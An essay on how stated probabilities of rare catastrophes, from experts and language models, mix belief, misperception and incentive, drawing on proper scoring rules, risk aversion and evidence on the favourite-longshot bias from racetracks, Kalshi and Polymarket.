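# Separating belief from incentive in stated probabilities of rare catastrophes, from human experts and language models

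## What can a stated probability of a rare catastrophe mean?

Published estimates of the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) causes a catastrophe range from less than 1% to nearly 100%. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* lists 99.99% from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy and 10% to 25% from Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives a panel of experts' estimates as 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, and the median estimates of four leading AI models as 0.47% and 6% for the same years.

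Some of this spread exists because people are answering different questions. Axios notes that some of them use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilization or a loss of human control. The Forecasting Research Institute asks its AI models about an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population. The assumed pace of AI progress also matters. In the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert's figure for 2030 was 0.08% if progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. Even though the four AI models all forecast the same event by 2050, their figures ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%.

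Even when the question is clear, a speaker who states a probability of 2% may believe it, may believe the probability is much smaller but have made a mistake in putting it into numbers, or may have had an incentive to give that number. If an event would kill 800 million people, someone who believes its probability is 0.1% but says 2% implies 16 million expected deaths instead of 800,000.

### Belief, report and what comes between them

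A *report* is the probability that an agent, either a person or a language model, states when asked. A *belief* is the probability that best explains how the agent acts across many decisions, even if the agent states a different number.

One reason to define belief through action is that nobody can observe a belief directly. Economists and psychologists who ask people for probabilities have long had this problem. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) points out that they often judge their methods by how well the answers predict what people then do. Another reason, for language models, is that the definition leaves open whether a model has anything like a human state of mind.

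Actions alone do not reveal an agent's beliefs, because they also depend on its *preferences*: what it wants, including its attitude to risk and how much worse it finds one error than another. In the standard theory of choice, an agent evaluates each action by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the products, then picks the action with the highest total. If the probability doubles and the value at stake halves, the choice stays the same. Yamin and colleagues give the example of a medical AI agent that fails to ask a patient follow-up questions. The agent may be overconfident about the diagnosis, or it may prefer not to bother the patient. These problems need different fixes, but a skipped question does not show which one is present.

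*Misperception*, an error in judging or handling a probability, can also distort a report, even when only accuracy is rewarded. An agent may misread the evidence and sincerely hold a wrong belief, or it may act on a sound belief but state the wrong number for it.

*Incentive* is anything that makes one report benefit the forecaster more than another. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, lists attention and reputation among the usual motives for forecasting, and retells an extreme case from Carissa Véliz's book *Prophecy*. King Louis XI of France had decided to execute his astrologer, but first asked the man to predict his own death. The astrologer saved his life by answering that he would die three days before the king. Incentive alone determined that forecast, so it held no information about when anyone would die.

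After a language model has learned to predict text, developers use examples, human ratings or scored outcomes to shape its answers. Yamin and colleagues raise the possibility that this stage, called post-training, leads a model to state systematically distorted probabilities while basing its decisions on other quantities.

### Why a proper score rewards honesty

The usual check on a set of forecasts is *calibration*, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. If it rains on a fifth of the days for which a forecaster said 20%, those forecasts are calibrated. This is a weaker property than it sounds, because a forecaster who ignores the sky and states the long-run average every morning will also be calibrated. Calibration is also distinct from sincerity, since an agent can sincerely hold a badly calibrated belief.

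Paying forecasters for accuracy is an obvious way to get sincere reports, but some payment formulas reward insincere ones. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) starts with a seemingly fair formula that pays the forecaster the probability she gave to whatever happened. Suppose she believes that tomorrow will be sunny with probability 70%, cloudy with 20% and rainy with 10%. Her expected payment is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.54 if she reports those probabilities, but 0.7 if she claims to be certain of sun. Under the same formula, a forecaster who thought a catastrophe was unlikely would do best to report its probability as zero.

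A *proper scoring rule* is a payment or score whose expected value is highest when a risk-neutral forecaster, one who cares only about the average payment, reports its belief. The best-known example is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better, so a payment would subtract it from some fixed sum. For an agent with belief *p* and report *r*:

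expected Brier score = *p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*²

= (*r* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The agent cannot change the term *p*(1 − *p*), which reflects how uncertain the event is. The other term is a square, and it reaches its minimum of zero only at *r* = *p*. The agent therefore minimizes its expected loss by reporting *p*, and a misstatement raises that loss by the square of its size.

Neyman also gives a geometric argument that covers every proper rule. With the score reversed so that higher is better, an honest forecaster's expected score, plotted against its belief, is a curve that bends upward, because a forecaster who is nearly sure of the outcome expects a better score than one who is at 50%. An agent who believes *p* but reports *r* has an expected score equal to the height at *p* of the straight line that touches the curve at *r*. That line lies below the curve everywhere except at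 *r*, and the gap between them at *p* is how much expected score the agent loses by misreporting.

The Brier score penalizes misreporting a small probability very little. An agent who believes 0.1% and says 2% has an expected loss of 0.019², or about 0.0004 on a scale from 0 to 1, the same as if it believed 50% and said 51.9%. The *log score*, the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, is also proper, but with natural logarithms the expected loss is about 0.016 for the misreport near zero and 0.0007 for the one near 50%. A forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens scores minus infinity. Neyman recommends the log score when the person asking cares about the difference between very low and extremely low probabilities, as with catastrophes.

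### Four ways to arrive at 2%

Suppose an agent says the probability of some catastrophe is 2% but may really believe it is 0.1%. The agent and the 0.1% are hypothetical, while the 2% is the expert panel's figure for 2050. These possibilities are easier to compare in odds. The *odds* of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, and the *log-odds* are the natural logarithm of the odds.

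| Probability | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | −6.91 |
| 2% | 1 to 49 | −3.89 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 98% | 49 to 1 | +3.89 |

Probabilities of 0.1% and 2% are only 1.9 percentage points apart, but their odds differ by a factor of about 20. On the log-odds scale, that is the same distance as from 50% to about 95%. At least four different accounts of the agent could explain the same stated 2%.

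(a) The agent believes the probability is 2%. That belief may be wrong, but any dispute is then about the evidence, and the stated probability needs no correction as a report of the belief.

(b) The agent believes 0.1% but multiplies the log-odds of its belief by a slope of 0.56 when it reports. The log-odds change from −6.91 to about −3.9, so it reports about 2%. This is a case of *compression*, in which reports move toward a middle value and are therefore too high for small probabilities and too low for large ones.

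(c) The agent believes the probability *p* is 0.1%, but treats a missed catastrophe as 20 times as bad as a false alarm when choosing what to report. If it picks the report *r* that minimizes 20*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*², then *r*/(1 − *r*) = 20*p*/(1 − *p*), so the reported odds are 20 times the odds it believes. Odds of 1 to 999 become 20 to 999, or a probability of 1.96%.

(d) The agent believes 0.1%, earns a payment based on the Brier score and is risk-averse, meaning that it prefers a sure payment to a gamble with the same average. It reports a probability closer to 50% than it believes, because its payment then depends less on whether the catastrophe happens.

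Compression of the kind in (b) is common in people. Psychologists often describe it with an equation that *Dissecting Bayes* takes from Zhang and Maloney:

log-odds of report = γ × log-odds of true value + (1 − γ) × log-odds of *p*₀

Here γ is the slope and *p*₀ is the one probability the equation leaves unchanged. When *p*₀ is 50%, the last term is zero and only the slope matters. In an experiment in *Automatic and Fast Encoding of Representational Uncertainty*, 22 people watched sequences of displays and reported a relative frequency from the last one. Most overstated small values and understated large ones, though a few did the reverse. The equation mainly describes this pattern, as *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function* (2025) points out, and does not identify its cause. With *p*₀ at 10% instead of 50%, a slope of 0.36 also turns 0.1% into 2%, so a single report does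 not determine even the details of (b).

Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, found that the language models in their forecasting system similarly hedged toward 50%. They improved the system's accuracy by multiplying the log-odds of its forecasts by √3, about 1.73. The same multiplication would undo a slope of 0.58, which would turn a belief of 0.1% into a report of 1.8%, very close to the example.

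But it would be rash to apply that correction to a forecast of catastrophe. The team took √3 from earlier theoretical work, and the best multiplier for its own data was 2.27. Most of the improvement came from forecasts between 20% and 40% or between 60% and 80%. The Brier score hardly changes near the ends of the scale. Raising a correct forecast from 99.5% to 99.9%, for example, improves it by 0.000024. The results therefore provide almost no evidence about the right multiplier at 0.1%. It is also unclear whether the hedging is misperception. Alur and colleagues report that when models gave 95% to things that were certain, the models offered reasons such as "unexpected things might happen, and we need to be safe". That sounds more like caution about being wrong, which is a preference, or like a habit that training rewarded.

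The cause matters because each one has its own remedy. The remedy for (b) is to recalibrate by stretching the log-odds back out. The remedy for (c) is to separate the forecast from the decision, so that the forecaster reports only the probability and the decision-maker weighs the consequences of each error when choosing what to do. The remedy for (d) is a payment that does not lead a risk-averse agent to shade its answer.

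Without that separation, the harm of a missed catastrophe can be counted twice, once in the agent's report and again in the decision based on it. Suppose a regulator considers a missed catastrophe 100 times as bad as a false alarm, and so should act when the probability is above about 1%. The regulator would hold off if given the agent's belief of 0.1%, but acts on the report of 2%. This in effect treats a missed catastrophe as 2,000 times as bad as a false alarm, a weighting nobody chose. Recalibrating can also introduce an error if the agent sincerely believes 2%, because it would turn a sound report into 0.1%, which is too low by a factor of 20.

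More reports from the same agent would help somewhat. Suppose it believes another harmful event is 90% likely. Under (b) it would say 78%, and under (c) 99.4%, because compression pulls high probabilities down while a fear of missing catastrophes pushes them up. Separating (b) from (d) is harder because both pull reports toward 50%. The natural test is to change the payment and see whether the reports move.

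### Why rarity makes it hard

For everyday events, it is simpler to wait and compare the reports with what happens. This comparison can show whether a number is too high, though not the motive behind it. Rare events seldom provide enough outcomes for this check. If an event has probability *p* in each of *n* independent cases, the chance of seeing none at all is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*. The "rule of three", explained in *Missing data as data*, uses the same calculation to give a 95% confidence interval of 0 to 3/*n* for the rate of an event that has not occurred in *n* cases. Drug regulators rely on the rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

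By this rule, 150 comparable cases without a catastrophe are enough to cast doubt on a rate of 2%. Lowering the upper limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 cases. Estimating a rate of 0.1% to within half its value takes about 15 catastrophes, and so roughly 15,000 cases. Weather services and insurers can collect that many cases, but history is far too short to provide them for global catastrophes. There has been no nuclear war in the 80 years since 1945, and even if each year counts as an independent trial under the same conditions, which is a generous assumption, the upper limit on the risk is still almost 4% a year.

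Forecasts of extinction are even harder to check. The psychologist Philip Tetlock held forecasters accountable by tying each forecast to something measurable, setting a deadline and waiting. Harford observes that waiting does not work well for predictions of human extinction. The only result anyone could ever record is that extinction has not happened yet, and the lowest forecast always scores best against that record.

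Harford sees some promise in also asking about smaller disasters, which people can observe and which may tell us something about larger ones. The Forecasting Research Institute has done this with its experts, who gave a median probability of 62% that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by 2050. Forecasts like that can eventually be checked. But a good record on likely events is weak evidence about unlikely ones, because compression has little effect near the middle of the scale. With a slope of 0.56, an agent who believes 70% says 62%, and its odds are off by a factor of only 1.4. Detecting that error would take many outcomes, yet the same slope inflates the odds twentyfold when the agent believes 0.1%.

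## Why do bettors overpay for longshots, and is the cause taste or error?

Unlike forecasts of catastrophe, prices in betting markets can be checked against a large number of outcomes. Every horse race puts prices on unlikely events and settles them within minutes, so a researcher with enough races can check how often horses priced at a 2% chance of winning do win. Such horses win less often than their prices imply, while favorites win more often. This *favorite-longshot bias* costs people who back longshots a lot of money. Economists have argued for decades about whether those people enjoy long odds (preference) or misjudge them (misperception).

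### From odds to probabilities

If a horse at odds of 49/1 wins, its backers make a profit of $49 for every $1 they bet and get the dollar back. They break even if such horses win one race in 50, so the odds imply a probability of 2%. In general, odds of *O*/1 imply a probability of 1/(*O* + 1). A strong favorite might be at 1/4, which means a profit of 25 cents on the dollar and an implied probability of 1/1.25, or 80%.

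Across a race, these probabilities add up to more than 100% because the track keeps some of the money. American tracks use the *parimutuel* system, in which all bets go into one pool, the track takes its share, and the people who backed the winner divide the rest. If the track keeps 20%, the horse at 49/1 has attracted 1.6% of the money and the favorite at 1/4 has attracted 64%. Researchers usually treat these lower figures as the market's probabilities.

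R. M. Griffith first described the favorite-longshot bias in 1949. In 1977 Mukhtar Ali studied more than 20,000 races and found that bettors overstated low winning probabilities and understated high ones, according to *Time-Varying Favorite—Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (Qiu and Qiu, 2026). *Explaining the Favorite-Longshot Bias* (Snowberg and Wolfers, 2010) plotted Griffith's results beside later ones and its own, and showed that the pattern had hardly changed in 50 years. It also found the bias in Australia and Britain. A few studies have found no bias. Kelly Busche and Christopher Hall saw none in 2,653 Hong Kong races, and Busche later saw none in another 2,690 there and 1,738 in Japan.

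In the United States between 1992 and 2001, betting the same amount on every horse would have lost 23% of the money staked. Backing only favorites would have lost 5.5%, and backing only horses at 100/1 or longer about 61%. A 61% loss at exactly 100/1 would mean that the horse wins 0.39% of the time, while its share of the pool (again with a 20% cut) implies 0.79%. The market's estimate is therefore about twice the true chance, a much smaller overstatement than the factor of 20 for the agent who believes 0.1% and says 2%. If horses at 49/1, nominally a 2% chance, won only 0.1% of their races, their backers would lose 95% of their money.

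### Two explanations that fit equally well

Suppose the track takes no cut and horses at 49/1 win 1% of the time. A bettor who buys a $1 ticket then has a 1% chance of being paid $50, so he pays $1 for a ticket worth 50 cents on average.

Bettors may know the true chance is 1% but like risk, so that they value a $50 payout 100 times as much as the dollar they give up, instead of 50 times. Or they may care only about their average winnings but treat a 1% chance as if it were 2%. This is *probability weighting*, which also appears in laboratory experiments on gambles. Both explanations make the ticket worth exactly its price, because 1% × 100 and 2% × 50 both equal 1.

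Snowberg and Wolfers built a model of each kind and fitted both to win bets, which are bets on a single horse to come first. In the risk-love model, bettors know the probability *p* that a horse at odds *O*/1 wins, and they attach a value *U*(*O*) to winning at those odds. A lost bet has a value of 0 and not betting has a value of 1. Bettors are indifferent between betting and not betting when

*U*(*O*) = 1/*p*

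In the misperception model, money counts at face value, but bettors replace *p* with a weighted probability π(*p*):

π(*p*) = 1/(*O* + 1)

Each winning probability comes with only one payoff, so either curve can explain the entire bias, and no number of win bets can show which is right without further assumptions about the curves' shapes. Bruno Jullien and Bernard Salanié tried to settle the question from win bets alone and favored misperception, while Amit Gandhi made a similar attempt and favored preferences.

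The fitted weighting curve is close to a formula by the economist Drazen Prelec, π(*p*) = exp(−(−ln *p*)^0.928). The formula gives a 1% chance a weight of 1.6% and a 0.1% chance a weight of 0.25%, although the second figure is an extrapolation because the data only cover odds up to 200/1.

Both labels cover more than their names suggest. "Risk love" also includes bettors who want to brag about a big win or enjoy holding a ticket. As Snowberg and Wolfers acknowledge, the weighting curve could describe people who know the probabilities but still give unlikely wins extra weight when they choose. That would be a preference, even though it has the same mathematical form as an error.

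### Using compound bets to separate them

Racetracks also sell bets on combinations of horses. An *exacta* names the first two finishers in order, a *quinella* names the first two in either order, and a *trifecta* names the first three in order. Snowberg and Wolfers realized that the two models, which fit win bets equally well, give different prices for these combinations.

If horse A is at 4/1 and horse B is at 9/1, their implied chances of winning are 20% and 10%. To estimate B's chance of coming second if A wins, the misperception model divides B's 10% by the 80% shared by all the horses except A. This gives 12.5%, or odds of 7/1. (This shortcut, the Harville formula, treats the contest for second place as a new race without the winner.) In the model, the bettor judges the two steps separately, so the exacta payout is the product of their payouts, 5 × 8 = 40, or odds of 39/1. For B first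 and A second, the same method gives 10 × 4.5 = 45, or 44/1. The actual odds on such exactas also averaged 39/1 and 44/1. For the quinella, which covers both orders, the predicted and actual odds were both about 20/1.

In the risk-love model, only the final payoff matters. A bettor who accepts poor value on a 39/1 horse should accept equally poor value on a 39/1 exacta, even if both horses in it have short odds. The model therefore predicts lower exacta payouts than the misperception model does, with a gap that widens as the odds get longer.

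The full data covered 865,934 American races with 6.4 million starts. After cleaning, 206,808 races had usable payoffs for at least one kind of compound bet. The errors below are average differences between the predicted and actual prices, as a percentage of the actual price.

| Bet | Number of bets | Risk-love error | Misperception error | How often misperception was closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
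| Exacta | 197,551 | 34.3% | 28.0% | 57.9% |
| Quinella | 70,169 | 39.0% | 36.3% | 54.0% |
| Trifecta | 137,756 | 100% | 57.4% | 71.1% |

The misperception model did better on all three, but its lead on quinellas was small, and it missed trifecta prices by more than half on average. It also did better without the Harville formula, when Snowberg and Wolfers estimated the chances of second place directly from the data. Its errors were then 24.4% on exactas and 49.0% on trifectas, compared with 33.7% and 98.0% for the risk-love model.

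The evidence on rare events is limited. In about 70% of the exactas, both horses had odds shorter than 10/1, so most of the evidence is about steps with a chance of around one in ten or more. At long odds, neither model explained the prices well.

Another test used the odds on exactas and quinellas together to infer, given which two horses finished first and second, the probability that the shorter-priced one won. Under risk love, the probability of the order that occurred is *U*(quinella odds)/*U*(exacta odds). With an exponential curve for *U*, which fits the win bets reasonably well, the example above gives A a 44% chance in the races A won and B a 37% chance in the races B won, so the winner's predicted chance is below half in both cases. Across 60,288 races, a regression of the actual winners on the risk-love predictions had a coefficient of −0.59, meaning that the shorter-priced horse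 tended to win less often when its predicted chance was higher. The coefficient for the misperception model was 0.63, where 1 would mean that outcomes moved one for one with its predictions.

### The assumption behind the test

These results depend on how bettors combine probabilities. In the misperception model, bettors weight the chance of each step and then multiply the results. Snowberg and Wolfers show that if bettors instead work out the overall chance of the combination and weight that, the misperception model gives the same prices as the risk-love model, so the test cannot tell them apart.

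The test therefore rejects any account in which bettors treat an exacta like a single bet with the same overall odds, whether they love risk and have accurate beliefs or misperceive the overall chance. Snowberg and Wolfers defend their assumption that bettors evaluate an exacta step by step with experiments by Colin Camerer and Teck Hua Ho, whose subjects generally did not reduce multi-stage gambles to single ones. The assumption is plausible, but the racetrack data support it only in combination with misperception.

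The distinction also affects the size of the error. Under Prelec's formula, someone who considers a one-in-a-thousand event as a whole treats its probability as 0.25%. If the same event requires three steps that each have a one-in-ten chance, weighting each step separately and multiplying the results gives 0.15%. So even if probability weighting is the correct explanation, its effect on a rare event depends on how people break the event down.

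### Explanations that need neither taste nor error

Both models describe the market as if one typical bettor set every price. Gandhi and Serrano-Padial (2012), in *Does Belief Heterogeneity Explain Asset Prices*, drop this assumption and show that disagreement alone can produce the bias. In their model, risk-neutral bettors each back the horse whose chance of winning they think is highest relative to its price. Someone who thinks a longshot has a 0.1% chance will not back it at a price of 2%. But a parimutuel pool offers no way to bet against a single horse, and a horse's price is its share of the money bet. If bettors with 2% of the money think the longshot has a 5% chance and back it, its price will be 2%, even if everyone else correctly believes its chance is 0.1%.

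Gandhi and Serrano-Padial fitted this model to horse races and estimated that about 70% of bettors had almost exactly correct beliefs, while the beliefs of the rest varied widely. Only about 5% of bettors had to prefer extreme longshots to the average horse to produce the overpricing in the data. The model explained prices substantially better than risk love or probability weighting did.

The most interesting evidence comes from comparing races on the same day at the same track. The bias was much stronger in "maiden" races, which are for new horses that bettors know little about. The model explains this with the same mix of bettors, whose opinions vary more when they have less information. It is harder to see why a taste for risk would change from one race to the next. Bettors might misperceive probabilities more when information is poor, but a fixed weighting curve would not allow for that.

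Snowberg and Wolfers argue that their compound-bet test also counts against models of disagreement such as Ali's. Their argument again holds only if bettors judge a combination by its overall chance. Bettors who disagree about each horse's speed might well judge the combination one step at a time, applying their differing beliefs at each step, so the two findings do not necessarily conflict.

Private information can have a similar effect. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2008), in *Surprised by the Parimutuel Odds?*, consider bettors who each know something about the horses and bet at the same time. The final odds reveal what the others knew, but only after betting closes. Suppose two horses are evenly matched and ten bettors each have an independent tip that is right 60% of the time. If six back A and four back B, the odds imply a 60% chance for A. Someone who saw all ten tips would start from even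 odds, multiply by 1.5 for each tip favoring A, and divide by 1.5 for each tip favoring B. That gives A odds of 2.25 to 1, or a 69% chance. B's price of 40% is therefore too high, even though no bettor likes risk or misjudged their own evidence.

The bias can also go the other way. In Ottaviani and Sørensen (2010), *Noise, Information, and the Favorite-Longshot Bias in Parimutuel Predictions*, its direction and size depend on how much private information there is relative to noise. If most people bet at random, a horse may have long odds merely because few people happened to choose it, and its real chance of winning will be better than those odds imply.

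A laboratory experiment gives some support to misperception, or at least inattention, as the cause. In *Information Aggregation and Beliefs in Experimental Parimutuel Betting Markets* (Koessler, Noussair and Ziegelmeyer, 2007), groups of eight people played 20 rounds of a betting game in which they held different information. The favorite-longshot bias appeared when participants only placed bets, and also when observers assessed the probabilities for them. It disappeared when the bettors themselves had to assess the probabilities. If a stable taste for long odds caused the bias, it should have persisted. But the market also combined the participants' information better when bettors assessed the probabilities, so clearer thinking about what others knew may have mattered as much as correcting small probabilities.

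Bookmakers have their own reason to offer poor odds on longshots, because a customer with inside information can cost them far more at 100/1 than at even money. This may add to the bias in Britain, but it cannot explain the bias in American races, where the odds come from a pool. Whelan's *How Do Prediction Market Fees Affect Prices and Participants?* shows that fees can also lower the returns on cheap bets. Kalshi, a large American exchange for bets on events, used to charge people who accepted an offer a fee of 7% × *P*(1 − *P*) on a contract with price *P*. The fee was about a third of a cent at both 5 cents and 95 cents, which is 6.7% of the cheap contract's price but only 0.35% of the expensive one's.

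### Evidence from prediction markets

On prediction markets such as Kalshi and Polymarket, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise, so a price of 2 cents corresponds to a probability of 2%. These markets cover elections, inflation and the weather as well as sports. Traders can bet against an event by buying the opposite contract.

Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026), in *Makers and Takers*, analyzed 46,282 Kalshi contracts from 2021 to April 2025, with 313,972 prices counting both sides of each trade. On average, buyers of contracts at 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money, while buyers of contracts above 50 cents earned a small profit. People who accepted someone else's offer lost an average of 31% per contract, compared with 10% for those who posted offers and waited, but both groups did badly on cheap contracts. The longshot bias was present in every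 year, though it looked weaker in 2025.

Bürgi and colleagues could not reproduce these returns with a model in which traders disagreed but were right on average. They also had to assume that traders' average belief lay about 9% of the way from the true probability toward 50%. They call this bias modest, and it does move a true probability of 40% only to 40.9%, but it moves 0.1% to 4.6%. The racetrack curve moved 0.1% to 0.25%. The two estimates differ by a factor of 18 at 0.1%, the probability that matters here, and the data don't show which is closer, since Kalshi has no prices below 1 cent and the racetrack curve stops at about 0.5%.

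The evidence from Polymarket is less consistent. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, studied 588 million trades by 2.48 million accounts from November 2022 to March 2026. The average return on longshots depended on whether they pooled all the money, counted every market equally, or counted every event equally. An event such as an election may include a separate market for each candidate.

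| Method of averaging | Contracts under 10 cents | Contracts under 5 cents |
|---|---|---|
| All money pooled | −19.35% | −17.94% |
| Every market counts equally | −6.30% | −0.53% |
| Every event counts equally | +4.09% | +8.04% |

Longshots in events with many markets did worse than others, and so did those that attracted the most money. The pooled loss of 19% is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from a 47% loss to an 8% gain, because a few large wins can change it. The error was tiny in terms of probability, since buyers of contracts under 10 cents paid 1.17 cents on average and those contracts paid off about 0.94% of the time.

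Politics and cryptocurrency markets on Polymarket showed the usual longshot bias under both main methods (pooling the money and counting markets equally). Sports longshots made money under both, although the gains were statistically compatible with zero. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe take the sports result as evidence against a general misperception of small probabilities, which should affect sports too. They also looked for a group of risk-lovers. The tenth of accounts with the strongest past tendency to buy longshots made 27% of the next month's longshot purchases and lost 22% on them, close to the 20% that other buyers lost. This is evidence against a small group of risk-lovers bearing most of the losses. It is little help in judging whether buyers in general have a mild taste for long odds, because people who buy similar contracts at similar prices should get similar returns whatever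 their motives.

Longshot overpricing also depends on when people trade. Moshrefi (2026), in *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays*, examined 23 million trades on Kalshi's basketball, baseball and hockey games. Prices matched results well between 30 and 240 minutes before trading closed, but in the last ten minutes, hockey contracts priced at 10 to 40 cents almost never paid off. Moshrefi interprets the shape of this error as the opposite of ordinary probability weighting, and suggests that traders with losing positions were paying for insurance. But the fitted curve maps prices to outcomes, whereas a weighting curve maps true probabilities to prices. Inverting the fitted curve shows the usual bias, with unlikely winners priced too high.

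Moshrefi also studied parlays, which pay only if several separate bets all win. Parlays on two to four games were priced about right, but the typical parlay was 7% too expensive with eight games and 31% too expensive with eleven. The individual games were accurately priced at the time, so a bettor who weighted each game's chance separately, as in Snowberg and Wolfers's model, should not have overpaid. The pattern could arise because bettors overweight the small overall chance of winning, because they like big payoffs, or because sellers add a markup. Moshrefi's data cannot distinguish among these three explanations.

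The longshot bias can reverse in weather markets. Qiu and Qiu studied Polymarket contracts on the daily high temperature in ten cities, covering 2,189 city-days and 8.5 million trades. Two days before the warmest part of the day, contracts priced at up to 10 cents were overpriced by about 0.9 percentage points. By the last few hours, they were slightly underpriced. Six hours ahead, the error was much larger for contracts priced between 75 and 95 cents, which paid off about 10 percentage points less often than their prices implied.

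### What a price of 2% reveals about beliefs

A market price comes from a trade between people, not from one person's report. When a contract trades at 2 cents, one person has paid 2 cents for it and another has paid 98 cents for the opposite side, which suggests that they disagree.

Bürgi and colleagues describe Charles Manski's result on how little one can infer about traders' average belief from a price. Suppose that traders have equal wealth, do not mind risk, and put all their money on the side they prefer. At a price of 2 cents, the two sides balance when 2% of traders think the probability is above 2% and the other 98% think it is lower. If the small group believes barely more than 2% and the others believe zero, the average belief is 0.04%. If the small group is certain of the event and the others believe almost 2%, the average is 3.96%. A price of 2 cents is therefore compatible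 with an average belief of 0.1%.

Under other assumptions, the price exactly equals the average belief. *Prediction market prices under risk aversion and heterogeneous beliefs* (2017) proves that, when risk-averse traders share the same attitude to risk, this holds only if their utility is logarithmic. Traders with logarithmic utility would adjust their stakes to their wealth and the strength of their opinions. The median trade on Kalshi was $35, and Bürgi and colleagues think people there are very unlikely to bet this way.

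A price is more useful as a guide to how often similar events happen. If a 2-cent contract had the average loss of cheap contracts on Kalshi, the event would happen about 0.8% of the time. The pooled loss on Polymarket implies 1.6%, and the racetrack curve implies 1.3%. These estimates suggest that a price of 2% is typically too high by a factor of 1.2 to 2.5, far less than the factor of 20 needed to turn 0.1% into 2%. But they are based on averages over many contracts that settled soon, and a single price could be much further off.

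Prices for rare and distant events are also distorted in ways that race prices are not. The lowest possible price on Kalshi is 1 cent, so a contract on an event with a 0.1% chance cannot trade at less than ten times its expected value. Long waits for payment also distort prices, which is how Lionel Page and Robert Clemen explained overpriced longshots on an earlier prediction market. A trader who is certain that no catastrophe will happen by 2050 could pay 98 cents today to collect $1 then, but that returns less than 0.1% a year. Unless the exchange pays interest, the trader would do better to put the money in a savings account and leave the price of the catastrophe contract at 2 cents. The price may also reflect the possibility of a catastrophe so bad that people who bet on it could not collect.

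## When does a proper scoring rule fail to reveal a small probability?

A scoring rule avoids one problem with market prices because it does not depend on other people's opinions. But honest reporting is the best strategy only if the forecaster is risk-neutral and bases her decisions on the probabilities she believes. Even then, she may lose almost nothing by misreporting. Both problems are serious when the probability is small.

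### How risk aversion changes the report

Suppose a forecaster who reports a probability *r* is paid $100 times 1 minus her Brier score, or $100 × [1 − (*r* − *y*)²], where *y* is the outcome (1 or 0). *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) gives the example of an analyst who believes that a project has a 75% chance of success. An honest report pays $93.75 if the project succeeds and $43.75 if it fails, which averages $81.25 given her belief. A report of 50% pays $75 either way, which a sufficiently risk-averse analyst prefers.

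The gamble is much more lopsided when the event is rare. If the forecaster believes a catastrophe has a 0.1% chance, an honest report pays almost exactly $100 if nothing happens and 20 cents if the catastrophe happens. Reporting 2% instead costs her 4 cents if nothing happens and pays her an extra $3.76 in a catastrophe. In effect, she pays 4 cents for insurance worth about 0.4 cents on average (a 0.1% chance of $3.76). A risk-neutral forecaster would refuse, but a risk-averse one might accept.

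To find out how much insurance she buys, let *u* be her utility, the value she attaches to each amount of money, and let *p* be her belief. She chooses *r* to maximize

*p* × *u*(1 − (1 − *r*)²) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(1 − *r*²)

Raising *r* slightly increases her payment at a rate of 2(1 − *r*) if the event happens and reduces it at a rate of 2*r* if it does not. How much she cares about each change depends on her marginal utility, *u*′, which is the value to her of a little more money. At the best report, the expected gain and loss in utility are equal:

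*p* × *u*′(payment if it happens) × 2(1 − *r*) = (1 − *p*) × *u*′(payment if it does not) × 2*r*

Rearranging gives

*r*/(1 − *r*) = *p*/(1 − *p*) × *u*′(payment if it happens)/*u*′(payment if it does not)

The reported odds are therefore the believed odds times a ratio of marginal utilities. For a risk-neutral forecaster, the ratio is 1. A risk-averse forecaster values an extra dollar more when she has less money, so the ratio is above 1 for any event that leaves her with the smaller payment. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller (2012), in *Proper Scoring Rules and Risk Aversion*, derive the same relation for smooth proper rules that treat the two outcomes symmetrically, including the log score. They prove that risk-averse forecasters report probabilities closer to 50% than they believe, and that this bias grows with risk aversion.

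A common choice for *u* is exponential utility, *u*(*z*) = −exp(−θ*z*), where a higher θ means more risk aversion. The two payments differ by 1 − 2*r*, so the ratio of marginal utilities is exp(θ(1 − 2*r*)). Solving for *r* numerically gives these reports:

| Belief | Report if θ = 2 | Report if θ = 3.1 | Change in odds if θ = 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.9% | × 20 |
| 1% | 5.6% | 10.5% | × 12 |
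| 10% | 24% | 29% | × 3.7 |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | × 1 |
| 90% | 76% | 71% | × 0.27 |

A forecaster with θ = 3.1 is very cautious. She would value a coin flip for $100 or nothing at $21, whereas one with θ = 2 would value it at $28. But if she believes the probability is 50%, she still reports 50%, because that report pays the same whatever happens and so carries no risk. If she believes it is 60%, she reports 54%, which changes the odds by a factor of only 1.3.

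A taste for risk could explain why bettors overpay for longshots, but under the Brier score it would lead a forecaster with a belief of 0.1% to report even less than that. A single, stable attitude to risk therefore cannot explain both overpriced longshots and inflated reports of rare events.

### Changing the stakes

θ is proportional to the maximum payment. If the forecaster with θ = 3.1 could earn at most $10 instead of $100, her θ would be 0.31 and she would report 0.14%. With a maximum of $1,000, she would report about 40%, a figure that mostly shows how unrealistic exponential utility is over such a wide range of payments.

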